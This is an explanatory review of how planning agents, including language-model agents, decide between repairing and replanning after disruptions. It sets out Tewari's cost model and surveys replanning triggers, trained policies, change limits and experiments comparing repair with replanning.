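As language models make planning take fewer resources, the threshold for replanning falls. If replanning takes no resources and changing the plan carries no stability penalty, the baseline threshold is zero and the agent replans at every disturbance. This is because any damage makes repair take more work or leaves a slightly worse plan, and keeping the old plan has no offsetting benefit.

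A stability penalty, applied to changes in the plan, prevents this. With a stability penalty of 0.25, the threshold is about 0.48 if replanning itself carries no penalty and 0.65 if it carries a penalty of 3. Without a penalty for replanning itself, the agent's only reason to keep any of a damaged plan is that others are relying on it. Tewari predicts that agents will revise their plans constantly unless the systems around them penalize changes. Each revision would serve the agent's own objective but create work for the people who approve plans and the other agents that coordinate with it.

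*A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues) describes a planetary rover that relies on a second rover to transmit its experimental results home. If the second rover switched to a new plan, those results could go unsent, even if the new plan took no time to compute.

But the model penalizes changed actions rather than broken commitments. In the warehouse experiment by Talamadupula and colleagues, the plans with the fewest changes generally broke the most commitments, so a uniform penalty would have favoured them. Such a penalty would also give relaying another rover's data the same weight as any other action, even when much more depended on it.

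The size of the charge is also an assumption. Tewari doesn't derive it from the behaviour of the people and systems affected, and leaves the choice to whoever deploys the agent. In the baseline, raising the charge from zero to 0.67 takes the agent from replanning after moderate damage to never replanning. The effect also grows with the length of the plan. If the plan had 60 actions instead of 30 and nothing else changed, a charge of 0.25 would put the threshold at 0.88, because replanning would disturb twice as many actions.

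The free-replanning result has an exception when shallow repair is also free. Suppose the agent can repair any damage up to a depth of 0.1 for free and with no loss of quality, perhaps by correcting a room number that appears in three places. The threshold then approaches 0.1 as replanning becomes free. Even an agent with no concern for other people gains nothing from a new plan when the damage is that slight.

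Unreliable planning can also be a reason to keep an old plan. In an extension of the model, Tewari lets replanning fail, which forces the agent to abandon the goal. Suppose planning uses no resources but fails one time in ten, and reaching the goal is worth 40 while abandoning it is worth 20. The risk of failure lowers the expected value of replanning by 2, so the agent behaves as though it lost 2 each time it replanned. If repair always works, the threshold at a stability price of zero is about 0.24. Cheap tokens are therefore not enough to make an agent abandon its plans at every disturbance, because replanning also has to be reliable.

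### Living with a worn plan

The calculations so far concern plans that the agent has to revise, but many disruptions make a plan worse without making it unworkable. For example, an agent that compiles a weekly sales report may find that one source now takes five extra minutes to load. The agent can still finish the report with its old plan, so it can choose whether to do anything about the delay.

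Tewari extends the model to a series of such changes, which arrive at random and add to the mismatch between the plan and the world. This mismatch lowers the agent's reward in each period. The agent can carry on, repair the plan, replace it or abandon the goal. If revising carried no penalty, the agent would never gain by carrying on with a mismatch. Because every revision does carry one, the agent should tolerate small mismatches, and so it continues with a plan it would never choose if it were starting afresh. Tewari borrows the term hysteresis for this.

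A version with two periods shows how much the agent should tolerate. Suppose a revision costs *κ*, the mismatch costs *θ* in each period that it lasts, and a new change disrupts the plan before the second period with probability *p*. If the agent revises now, it pays *κ*. If it waits, it pays *θ* now and, provided no new change arrives, *θ* again in the second period. A new change would leave the agent in the same position either way, so that case drops out. Waiting is the better choice when:

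*θ* + (1 − *p*)*θ* ≤ *κ*, or equivalently *θ* ≤ *κ* ÷ (2 − *p*)

If revising the plan carries a penalty of 3 and there is no chance of another change, the agent should tolerate a mismatch with a penalty of up to 1.5 per period. If there is a 50% chance of another change, it should tolerate up to 2, because a fix made now may soon be out of date.

This differs from Schut and Wooldridge's finding in Tileworld, where rapid change favoured agents that reconsidered more often. A Tileworld agent's target could disappear, making its journey worthless, whereas the worn plan here still works. Tewari has no proof that frequent disruption should make the agent more tolerant when plans have no fixed end, but it did in 22 of 25 randomly chosen versions of the model.

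### When patches accumulate

Each repair may leave the plan a little harder to work with. Tewari calls this patch debt and measures it by the number of repairs since the last new plan, so making a new plan resets it to zero. A plan with more repairs takes more resources to run in every later period.

At first, the agent repairs the plan because repair costs less than replanning. Each patch strengthens the case for replanning, until the agent replans and the cycle starts again. In one of Tewari's numerical examples, replanning costs 3.45 more than the simplest repair, and each patch adds 0.09 to the cost of every later period. The example discounts each period's costs by 5% relative to the one before, so a permanent cost of 0.09 per period is equivalent to 1.8 today. Two patches that the agent never cleared would therefore cost 3.6, slightly more than the extra cost of replanning.

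Patching the old plan indefinitely can be the best policy if the extra effort caused by the debt levels off below the extra effort of making a new plan. Some repairs also simplify a plan, for example by replacing three awkward steps with one. The model doesn't cover these repairs because, in it, every repair adds to the debt.

Some indirect evidence comes from software maintenance. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks drawn from real Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once on code containing the human developers' earlier changes and once on code containing the agent's own. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

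Agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes. In one project, an agent split the input text into lines incorrectly during the first task, then reused the faulty code in the second. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' version. Two-thirds of the code that agents carried over from their own earlier work already failed tests from earlier tasks.

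The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was not already solved. The debt therefore came mainly from faults the agent had left behind. Both versions had received the same number of changes, never more than two, so the experiment can't show what happens after 20 sound repairs. But the result is a reason for an agent to track failed checks as well as the number of patches.

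Passing every test may not be enough in the long run. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents' work deteriorates over repeated changes, cites earlier studies in which refining code introduced defects that correctness tests did not catch. In the trip example, the equivalent would be an itinerary that meets every stated requirement but has become so convoluted that the traveller misses a connection.

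### When is it worth measuring the damage?

An agent often knows that something has gone wrong before it knows how much of the plan is affected. It can find out by checking the remaining steps, running a simulation or testing its tools, all of which take time and computation. The most it should pay for this is the amount by which knowing the depth would improve its choice:

value of measuring = average payoff when the agent chooses after measuring − payoff of the best choice without measuring

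Suppose that, in the baseline with a stability price of zero, the damage is equally likely to be shallow (depth 0.1) or deep (depth 0.5). Replanning is worth 37 in either case. Repair is worth about 39.4 if the damage is shallow and 34.6 if it is deep, an average of just under 37, so without more information the agent should replan. If it measures the depth first, it can repair when the damage is shallow and replan when it is deep, for an average of about 38.2, so measuring is worth up to 1.2.

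If the depth could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, the agent would be very uncertain about the damage, but measuring it would not help, because every depth in that range is above the threshold of 0.32 and the agent would replan anyway. "Always replan" is a sound rule in this case. Likewise, an agent that usually meets shallow damage can repair without checking. Measuring can change what the agent does only when the possible depths lie on both sides of the threshold.

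The best choice also depends on the shape of the plan. In the single chain of 30 actions, with every action equally likely to break, an agent that doesn't know which one broke should replan. Finding out is worth about 0.5, because in 30% of cases the agent would learn that a repair was better. In the three chains of ten, the agent should repair without finding out which action broke. Knowing would change its decision in only 10% of cases and save just 0.15 in each, so finding out is worth about 0.015.

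These values assume the check reveals the exact depth. A check that missed some of the damage would be worth less, and could lead the agent to patch a plan it should have replaced. The agent also needs a reasonable idea of how likely each depth is. It might get this from a log of past disruptions, but a newly deployed agent wouldn't have one.

### Has anyone tested the model on agents?

Tewari did not run any agents. A separate program checked the mathematical claims and found no violations. The checks included 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model across 3,946 randomly generated sets of assumptions. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that a working agent's costs behave as the model requires.

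Tewari compares the model with two published sets of experiments. Fox and colleagues found that repair preserved more of the original plan, which supports the model's assumption about plan distance. Yuan and colleagues' travel results also support that assumption. Tewari places the success rates from the travel experiments on a diagram of the model by the severity of the disruption and the strength of the replanner, using judgement rather than values estimated from the data. One result, a near tie in success after single disruptions, fits the model only if the stability price is above zero. The experiments didn't measure that price, so the fit is only weak support for the model.

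Tewari discloses an affiliation with Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and possible holdings in companies that the paper's themes could affect.

A direct test would need data that most agent systems don't yet collect. An operator could use existing logs to find the resources used by repair and replanning, and could compute plan distance by comparing successive plans. The quality lost by repairing is harder to measure, because an agent normally uses only one of the two methods after a disruption. Tewari suggests occasionally running both on the same disruption and comparing the resulting plans.

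## How do language-model agents decide whether to replan?

To apply Tewari's rule, an agent would have to estimate how much of its plan is damaged and what each response would cost. Agents usually work from something easier to obtain, such as a step counter, a failed check or the model's own opinion of the plan. The main mechanisms are these, and one agent can combine several:

| Mechanism | What it uses | What it produces |
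|---|---|---|
| A new decision at every step | The conversation so far, including any plan in it | The next action, perhaps with an unannounced change of plan |
| Set triggers | A step count, a failed check or a measured change in the world | A call to the planner, or none |
| A prompted choice | The old plan, a record of the attempt and a description of the failure | A verdict on the old plan and a list of steps |
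| A trained policy | The conversation, or a few measurements | A new plan and an action, or just an action |
| Limits on change | The time since the last revision, or the likely benefit of another | Permission to revise the plan, or none |

### A new decision at every step

ReAct (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to write out some reasoning before each action, based on the task, its earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest result. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) classify this as an always-plan strategy.

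With this design, nobody has to predict what might go wrong. If a cancellation notice arrives, the model can account for it in its next action. But the model also reconsiders when nothing has happened, which uses tokens and gives it more chances to change course for no good reason. Because the thought is free text, a change of plan may look the same as a comment on the current one.

Current coding agents still choose each action this way, even if they also keep a written plan. The documentation for Claude Code and Codex explains when a user's message reaches the model, but not what happens to the rest of the plan, which has to be inferred. The old plan normally stays in the conversation alongside the new message, so the model's next output may continue the plan, repair it or ignore it. The choice between repairing and replanning is then implicit in the next action. If the model doesn't update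 its task list, the old items remain and could lead it to resume work the user no longer wants.

*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, using four language models and eight plan variations. The agent resolved more software issues when it received the standard plan, and periodic reminders helped it violate the plan less often and succeed more often. Without a plan, it fell back on workflows learned in training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. But the agent performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. A good plan can become a poor one when the user changes their mind, so reminders could become harmful if nobody revises the plan first.

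### Fixed plans and set triggers

In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes a plan at the start and the agent follows it until a trigger calls the planner again. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) specifies two triggers: the agent replans every *H* steps, and also if it exceeds its step budget for the current subgoal.

Suppose the travel agent reviews its plan every 20 actions and whenever it has spent 10 actions on one item. If the airline cancels the flight just after a review and every later action succeeds, the agent won't review its plan again for nearly 20 actions. By then it may have booked the hotel. With a shorter interval, the agent would notice the cancellation sooner, but it would also call the planner more often when nothing was wrong.

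The shortest replanning interval is a single step, which can work very well on a short task. *AEROS* (2026) compares two robot controllers on a task with an alignment step that failed at random 30% of the time. A fixed plan succeeded in 70% of 100 trials, as expected if every alignment failure made the trial fail. Replanning after each step succeeded in every trial, with an average of 4.4 steps instead of 3.7 and five planner calls instead of one. The experiment didn't include a controller that replanned only after a failed alignment, which might have done as well with fewer calls.

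Other triggers respond to changes in the world. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), an agent saves a snapshot of its surroundings when it makes a plan. It later calculates a staleness score from the time elapsed, its own movement, and changes in objects and hazards. Calculating the score doesn't require another call to the language model, but the size of a change is only a rough guide to how much it matters. A travel plan may still work after the booking site is redesigned, for example, but a one-word change in a flight's status can ruin it.

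An agent can avoid some of this problem by recording what it expects to happen and replanning when events contradict it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests this on an agent that shares a task with a partner. The agent interrupts its current activity if the partner's behavior contradicts its expectations. The paper compares this with replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finishes something or picks up a relevant item, and having a separate language model decide whether to replan.

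The rewards were comparable, but the contradiction trigger usually led to fewer than ten replans per episode, while the alternatives typically led to tens or more than a hundred. All the agents received the same observations and the same prompt about the partner's likely intentions, so the difference came from the trigger. The method requires an expectation that new information can contradict, so a travel agent that never recorded that the flight should still exist would have nothing to compare with the cancellation notice.

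A program can also decide when the language model is allowed to revise the plan. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes such a program for a version of Battleship in which some reports of hits and misses are wrong. The program tracks confidence in the current approach and permits a revision only if that confidence stays low for some time, so one misleading report doesn't overturn the plan. It then applies a preset revision or has a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, generate one. Battleship suits this method because the program can calculate where the ships are likely to be, whereas no comparable calculation is available for travel bookings.

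### Asking the model whether the plan is salvageable

In a more flexible approach, a trigger detects trouble and the model chooses the response. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) built a web agent that works this way in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* The model first divides a task into subgoals, such as searching for a product and filtering the results by price. It then attempts each subgoal by clicking, typing and taking other browser actions, and a separate language-model call checks whether the attempt worked. If a subgoal still fails after several attempts, the agent can replan once.

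The replanning prompt states that the previous plan failed and that the model must propose a new one. It includes the old plan, the action history and the failure, and lets the model either start over completely or continue from the last successful action. The model must state whether the original plan is salvageable and explain why. It then lists only the remaining steps if the plan is salvageable, or every step the task requires if it is not.

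The option to start over is ambiguous. Aghzal and colleagues describe it as a new plan based on the current situation, which would be replanning. But they prompt the model to ignore the previous attempt and plan from scratch, which is closer to a restart. On a shopping site, a model that followed the prompt literally could put the same item in the basket twice. The prompt also has no option to give up or to retry the old plan unchanged after what may have been a temporary fault.

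The researchers tested the agent on 104 tasks on live websites, using GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They do not report how often the models chose each option, so the results apply to the extra round of planning as a whole and cannot show whether the models chose well between the two options.

That extra round substantially increased the shares of subgoals and tasks that GPT-5 nano completed, although Aghzal and colleagues show the gains only in a chart, without exact figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The researchers compared results before and after replanning, so the improvement includes anything the agent would have gained by trying the old plan again.

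The revised plans worked better even though they looked less like plans written by people. Among GPT-5 nano's plans in ordinary language, the share of human-written steps with an exact counterpart in the model's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the share of the model's steps with no human counterpart rose from 29.4% to 35.0%. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that exploring the website helped the model write steps that were easier to carry out.

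They also tested plans in PDDL, a formal notation that gives each action preconditions and effects, like those in the forklift example. After replanning, the share of steps in the human plans that were missing from these plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The prompt may explain part of the increase, because it required a model that judged the plan salvageable to leave out the steps it had already completed, and a comparison with the full human plan could count those as missing.

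The prompted choice can also rest on a wrong diagnosis. Even with plans written by people, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, and about a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. Many failures therefore came from carrying out the plan badly. If a model wrongly attributes a misplaced click to the plan, it may discard a good plan and then make the same click again. The automatic check can also be wrong, as the researchers disagreed with it in nine of the 50 cases they reviewed.

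### Training a model to decide

The web agent decided once, after a failure, whether to replan. Paglieri and colleagues wanted a model to decide at every step whether it needed a new plan, but found that prompting alone was unreliable. Models told to plan only when necessary often planned at every step or never planned, so the researchers trained a model to make the decision.

They start from a comparison much like Russell and Wefald's rule for deciding whether to think. The agent should make a new plan if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

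gain from planning = expected reward with the new plan − expected reward with the current plan

cost of planning = cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

The token cost rises with the length of the plan. The cost of delay was practically zero in their experiments, because the simulated worlds paused while the model was thinking. Instability is the harm done by changing course too often, for example by abandoning one subgoal for another and then going back. They express it as:

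cost of instability = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans and *k* is a constant. If quality is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, planning at every step causes instability of 0.2*k* and planning every four steps causes 0.05*k*. If quality drops to 0.4, both figures triple. Perfect plans would cause no instability however often the agent made them. This could explain why replanning at every step worked so well for the robot in *AEROS*, if its planner was reliable.

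At each step, the model outputs either an action alone or a new plan followed by an action, without ever calculating these quantities. A new plan replaces the old one in the conversation. Training is supposed to make the model write a plan when doing so is worthwhile.

The main tests used Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. In the first training stage, Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate the plans and actions of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model had played 1,024 games, planning every two to 12 steps and using 16 planning prompts. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the smaller model on the same actions without the plans.

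In the second stage, the model played the game itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that earned more reward. The researchers first penalized frequent planning, among other things, but the agents often stopped planning altogether. They then removed the penalties, so excessive planning counted against an agent only if it lowered the agent's reward in the game.

| Model and training | When it plans | Average reward | Tokens generated |
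|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, examples only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, examples only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
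| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both stages | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the larger model, planning every four steps worked better than planning at every step or never planning. Planning at every step was barely better than never planning, despite using about 70 times as many tokens. After training on examples and with reinforcement learning, the small model slightly outscored the larger model's best result with 85% fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning without the examples made planning harmful, and the agent wrote a great many plans and scored lower than one that never planned.

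It is less clear how much of the harm from constant planning is due to instability. In a second test, agents had to find their way through a network they could only partly see. The agent that planned at every step doubled back most often, which is consistent with instability. But Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that long reasoning can distract a model from the information that matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly in Crafter when it always planned, partly because it confused the markers around a plan with those it had learned to use for its own reasoning. In the network test, Gemini did best when it planned rarely or never, so the best frequency depends on both the model and the task.

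Even after reinforcement learning, the agent neither finished 39% of its plans within 15 steps nor had a good reason to drop them, according to an assessment by GPT-5 mini. It finished 20% in that time and dropped the other 41% for good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. With the examples alone, it finished 16% and dropped 35% for good reason, so reinforcement learning brought a modest improvement.

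Training also made the agent better at following plans written by people. A person could tell it to go east and look for iron, then where to put a crafting table, then to make a pickaxe and collect a diamond. With this guidance, the agent found a diamond and completed the game after about 20 attempts, which it never did alone. People could not guide an agent trained only by imitation this well. This suggests that a model trained to replace its own plans can also accept replacements from a user, though nobody tested whether it would do so partway through a task such as booking a trip.

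Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, instead trained a separate decision-maker, using robots and simulated puzzles without a language model. At each decision, it chooses between a fast policy that acts on habit and a slower planner that looks a short, medium or long way ahead. Its inputs are the distance to the goal, its previous choice and the fast policy's uncertainty, plus a short history of all three. The researchers measure uncertainty by how much four neural networks disagree, treating disagreement as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

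In this system, a ten-step plan takes five units of time to make and ten to carry out at the default setting. The trained decision-maker reached its goals faster than any fixed strategy in all five environments. For a robot arm reaching around obstacles, it took an average of 12.2 units, compared with 30.0 for the best fixed strategy. In a navigation task, the gain was much smaller, at 39.6 units compared with 41.2. Without the measure of uncertainty, its average time on a box-pushing puzzle rose from 24.3 to 73.9 units.

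Labiosa and Hanna's decision-maker planned less often as planning became slower. Its training includes a penalty for planning time, so the agent learns that even a good plan may not be worth the wait. Schut and Wooldridge's agent in Tileworld planned more often as planning became slower, because their estimate left out that penalty.

But once this decision-maker has chosen a plan, the agent carries out every step before deciding again. The planner also has a perfect model of the world, which stays still while it plans. The experiment therefore shows how an agent can learn when to start planning, but not when to stop following a plan it already has, which an interrupted agent also has to learn.

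### Limiting how often a plan can change

If two plans are almost equally good, an agent that keeps comparing them may switch back and forth without making progress on either. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, illustrates this with a simulated robot choosing between two equally long routes around an obstacle. Each time the robot replans, a rounding error or a slight change in the estimated cost of one square can reverse its preference, so it may step towards one route and then the other even though the world hasn't changed. Howard calls this flip-flop, and calls it plan churn when a robot keeps rewriting the first few steps of its plan for a negligible improvement.

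Howard proposes several simple guards against needless switching. The agent can commit to a direction for a few steps, smooth out short-lived changes in its estimates, or always break ties the same way. It can also switch only when a new plan beats the current one by some margin. Suppose the travel agent has chosen a hotel at £120 a night and will switch only to save at least £10. It ignores a similar hotel whose price moves between £118 and £122, but switches if that price drops to £105. If the margin were too wide, the traveller would overpay. Howard's examples use a robot with a conventional route planner in a small grid, so they show how switching can arise but not how often language-model agents do it.

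*When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, a system that limits when robots that plan with language models can replan. It uses two counters. A cooldown stops the agent from calling the planner too soon after the last call. A commit window stops it from replacing a new plan before following it for a minimum number of steps. If failures persist, an override can lift both limits.

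In a review of cases where these limits blocked a replan, an override soon followed in all 13 commit-window cases and in 25 of the 34 cooldown cases, so the limits often delayed a replan instead of preventing it. The agent later recovered in all 13 commit-window cases and in 23 of the cooldown cases.

The benefit of the limits is hard to isolate because most tests also shortened the planner's prompt. In a navigation task with the full prompt, the system missed its time limit on 85.5% of planning calls without BRACE and 85.3% with it. Shortening the prompt without using BRACE reduced the figure to 3.6%. In a harder task, where robots had to pass a shoe, the system combining BRACE with a shorter prompt succeeded 80% of the time, while the unrestricted version always failed. However, the combined system replanned more often, 36.8 times per attempt compared with 30.4.

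A physical robot told to pick up fruit replanned less under the combined system, 1.9 times per attempt instead of 3.4, and its success rate rose from 24% to 40%. With no replanning, it succeeded only 8% of the time. The combined system can help, but these results don't show that fewer replans were the reason.

Cooldowns and commit windows also don't account for how much a revision changes. An agent has to wait the same number of steps to correct a room number as to rewrite the whole trip, and after that it can change everything. Tewari's stability price rises with the number of actions changed, so it would be higher for rewriting the trip.

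Another reason to limit repeated repair is that each attempt can damage a plan that was already sound. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one model call checks a proposed solution and another rewrites it. The checker may reject a good solution, and the rewrite may then break it.

Their stopping rule, VRR-Stop, compares the chance of fixing a bad solution with the chance of spoiling a good one. Let *b* be the probability that the current solution is sound, *α* the probability that a repair fixes an unsound one, and *β* the probability that a repair breaks a sound one. The expected gain from one more repair is:

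(1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*

The system should repair a solution again only if the repair is more likely to fix it than break it. This is true when *b*, the probability that the solution is already sound, is below *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), where *α* is the probability that a repair fixes an unsound solution and *β* is the probability that it breaks a sound one. Suppose repairs fix 40% of unsound solutions and break 10% of sound ones. The threshold is then 0.8, so the system should repair a solution that has a 70% chance of being sound but not one that has a 90% chance. If repairs broke 60% of sound solutions, the threshold would fall to 0.4 and the system should leave both solutions alone.

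To estimate *b*, the system checks each solution eight times and adjusts for the checker's known error rate. It estimates *α* and *β* from up to 300 earlier repairs with known results.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule mainly on small open models. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B solved school mathematics problems under conditions designed to make repair unreliable. With no repair, 70.0% of the final answers were correct. Five compulsory rounds of repair reduced this to 11.6%. VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 rounds, but its advantage over no repair was too small to rule out chance. The test is good evidence against repairing a fixed number of times when repair often does damage, but weaker evidence for repairing at all in those conditions. The system could also rewrite its solutions freely, whereas a half-finished trip includes payments that a rewrite can't undo.

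The rule fails if the checker can barely tell good solutions from bad ones. With Llama 3 8B as the checker, VRR-Stop misestimated the checker's reliability and kept repairing, and the share of correct answers fell to 22.3%, from 80.3% with no repair. A simpler fallback for such cases keeps the current solution unless a new one wins at least five more of the eight votes. With this fallback, 79.3% of answers were correct. When conditions favoured repair, the fallback reached only 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five compulsory rounds of repair.

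## Which did better when repair and replanning were compared directly?

Researchers have rarely tested repair and replanning on the same disruptions. The largest such comparison involving language models is the travel experiment by Yuan and colleagues. After a single disruption, the best replanner and the best repair method succeeded almost equally often, but the repair method kept much more of the itinerary. When several bookings failed at once, the best replanner succeeded slightly more often. A small repair used far more tokens than a new plan.

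### Three ways to revise a trip

Each case consists of a traveller's request, an itinerary the traveller has accepted, and one or more flights, hotels or attractions that have become unavailable. In 500 cases, one item is unavailable. A valid revision exists for 375 of these. In the other 125, the unavailable item is a hotel that the request requires, so the correct response is to report that no itinerary can meet the request. Another 200 cases have two or three items unavailable at once, and all of them have a solution. The traveller has not set off in any of the 700 cases, so no method has to work around finished steps.

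The replanner, LLM-Z3, calls a language model once to turn the request into a structured list of requirements. Z3, a constraint solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then builds an itinerary from whatever is still available. It checks up to 25 combinations of flights, hotels and other resources, and does not use the old itinerary.

The hierarchical repair method, IPyHOPPER, uses no language model. It represents the itinerary as a tree in which a large task, such as a stay in Porto, branches into smaller tasks and finally into individual bookings. When a booking fails, it works as follows:

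1. It goes to the task that the booking belonged to and looks for another way to carry out that task.
2. If it finds one, it simulates the rest of the itinerary, and starts a new repair at any later step that fails.
3. If it finds none, it moves up to the larger task above and tries again there.

The local editor, adapted from earlier work called iTIMO, gives a language model the request, the itinerary, the disruptions and the updated travel options. The model adds, replaces or deletes individual items and leaves the rest unchanged. It gets two rounds of editing for one disruption, three rounds for two disruptions and four rounds for three.

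### Similar success, different itineraries

In the table, "kept" is the average share of the original itinerary's components that survived in successful revisions.

| Method | Language model | Success, single | Kept, single | Success, compound | Kept, compound | Tokens per compound case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Z3 (replan) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% | 1,594 |
| LLM-Z3 (replan) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 65% | 85.5% | 57% | 1,086 |
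| LLM-Z3 (replan) | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 65% | 84.0% | 57% | 1,173 |
| IPyHOPPER (repair) | None | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% | 0 |
| Local editor (repair) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% | 67,631 |
| Local editor (repair) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% | 34,843 |
| Local editor (repair) | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 92% | 67.0% | 86% | 39,182 |

After single disruptions, the best replanner succeeded in 485 cases and IPyHOPPER in 484, too small a difference to rank them. Changing the language model had a much larger effect. Switching from Gemini to DeepSeek lowered the replanner's success rate by 12.4 percentage points with the same solver.

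IPyHOPPER, which repairs plans, preserved much more of the original plan than LLM-Z3 with Gemini, which replans. On the 346 single-disruption trips that both revised successfully, LLM-Z3 made an average of 6.8 changes and IPyHOPPER made one. This agrees with the 2006 experiments by Fox and colleagues.

On the compound cases, the replanner with Gemini fixed eight more trips than IPyHOPPER. The whole lead came from trips that had lost both a flight and an attraction, whether or not they had also lost a hotel, and the two methods tied on the rest. IPyHOPPER ran out of time on 12 of the 200 trips, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap.

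The local editor preserved as much as IPyHOPPER but failed more often, especially on compound disruptions. Its single-disruption scores also combine two abilities, fixing trips and recognizing impossible requests. With DeepSeek, the editor fixed 318 of the 375 fixable trips and the replanner fixed 338, but the editor scored higher overall because it recognized all 125 impossible requests and the replanner recognized only 85. With Qwen, the editor recognized fewer than half of the impossible requests, so a method that is good at revising plans may be bad at recognizing when to abandon one.

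### Why did the small edits use so many tokens?

The local editor usually changed only one or two items, yet on compound disruptions it used 32 to 42 times as many tokens as the replanner did with the same language model. With Gemini, the local editor took a median of 31 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the replanner.

Most of those tokens were input to the model. After single disruptions, the editor with Gemini made an average of 1.24 calls and used 23,469 tokens. Each reply was limited to 2,048 tokens, so output could account for at most about 2,500 of the total. The rest were the itinerary, the travel options and the instructions.

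The gap between the editor and the replanner comes from how much each uses its language model. IPyHOPPER also repairs plans, and it used no tokens. A replanner that used a language model to write a whole itinerary from the same travel options would read much the same material as the editor and write more.

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared repair and replanning using language models as the planners for both. The agents carried out household tasks in a simulator, using Llama 3.2, Mistral NeMo and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The SAGE planner divides a task into two to five subgoals. If a step fails, it rewrites only the unfinished part of that subgoal and uses a short conventional program to check that each new action is possible. The other planners rewrite the whole remaining plan.

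The researchers caused one failure partway through each task. Every method recovered every time, but SAGE averaged 1.18 model calls, while the others averaged between 2.87 and 3.71. This would be expected if repair takes less work than replanning, and it is the opposite of the travel result.

Bui and colleagues measured this saving only in the number of calls, which can differ greatly in length. They also report that SAGE uses about seven times as many tokens overall as a planner that writes its plan in one call. Recovering from a failed step does not guarantee finishing the task. In a separate check of 72 results, human raters judged that SAGE achieved the goal only 53% of the time.

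### What the travel results can't settle

In the travel experiment, the three methods differed in many ways besides how much of the plan they could change. The replanner could check 25 combinations, IPyHOPPER could search for 300 seconds, and the editor had a few rounds of corrections. They also received different feedback and chose from different sets of candidates. Yuan and colleagues therefore caution against attributing the results to repair or replanning itself.

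The preservation figures are especially biased against replanning because the replanner was not set up to preserve anything. If two hotels were equally valid, it did not favor the one already in the itinerary. A designer could add that preference to the solver, although the warehouse experiment by Talamadupula and colleagues suggests that this might make planning much slower. However, the replanner's 65% may be slightly inflated, because the city for each day counts as a component of the itinerary and the request may leave little choice of city.

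All the preservation figures exclude failed revisions. The local editor with Gemini kept an average of 86% of the itinerary on the 134 compound trips it fixed, but the other 66 aren't counted. A method that fixed only the easiest trips could therefore score very well. Comparing methods only on trips that both fixed removes part of this problem, and the gap between LLM-Z3 and IPyHOPPER stayed almost the same in that comparison. It is still unknown how much either method would have preserved on the trips it failed to fix.

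The experiment also can't isolate the effect of extra disruptions. The editor with Gemini fixed 46 of the 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of the 50 that had also lost an attraction. The two groups contained different itineraries, and the researchers did not match them for difficulty, so the second group may have been harder to fix even without the lost attraction.

Even with better controls, researchers would need something like Tewari's stability price to choose between an itinerary that is slightly more likely to work and one that changes less.

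### Why hierarchical repair can get stuck

IPyHOPPER was usually fast on compound disruptions, with a median time of 2.3 seconds, but it timed out on 12 of the 200 trips. Its average was 20.2 seconds. If each timeout counts as 300 seconds, the timeouts account for 18 seconds of that average, and the other 188 trips took about 2.4 seconds each.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, by Paul Zaidins and colleagues, gives a likely reason. It tests IPyHOPPER against two other hierarchical repair methods, SHOPFixer and REWRITE. IPyHOPPER uses chronological backtracking, so when it gets stuck, it undoes its most recent choice first. Suppose it has chosen a late flight, then one of ten hotels, then one of ten museums, and every museum closes before the flight lands. It may try all 100 combinations of hotel and museum before it reconsiders the flight.

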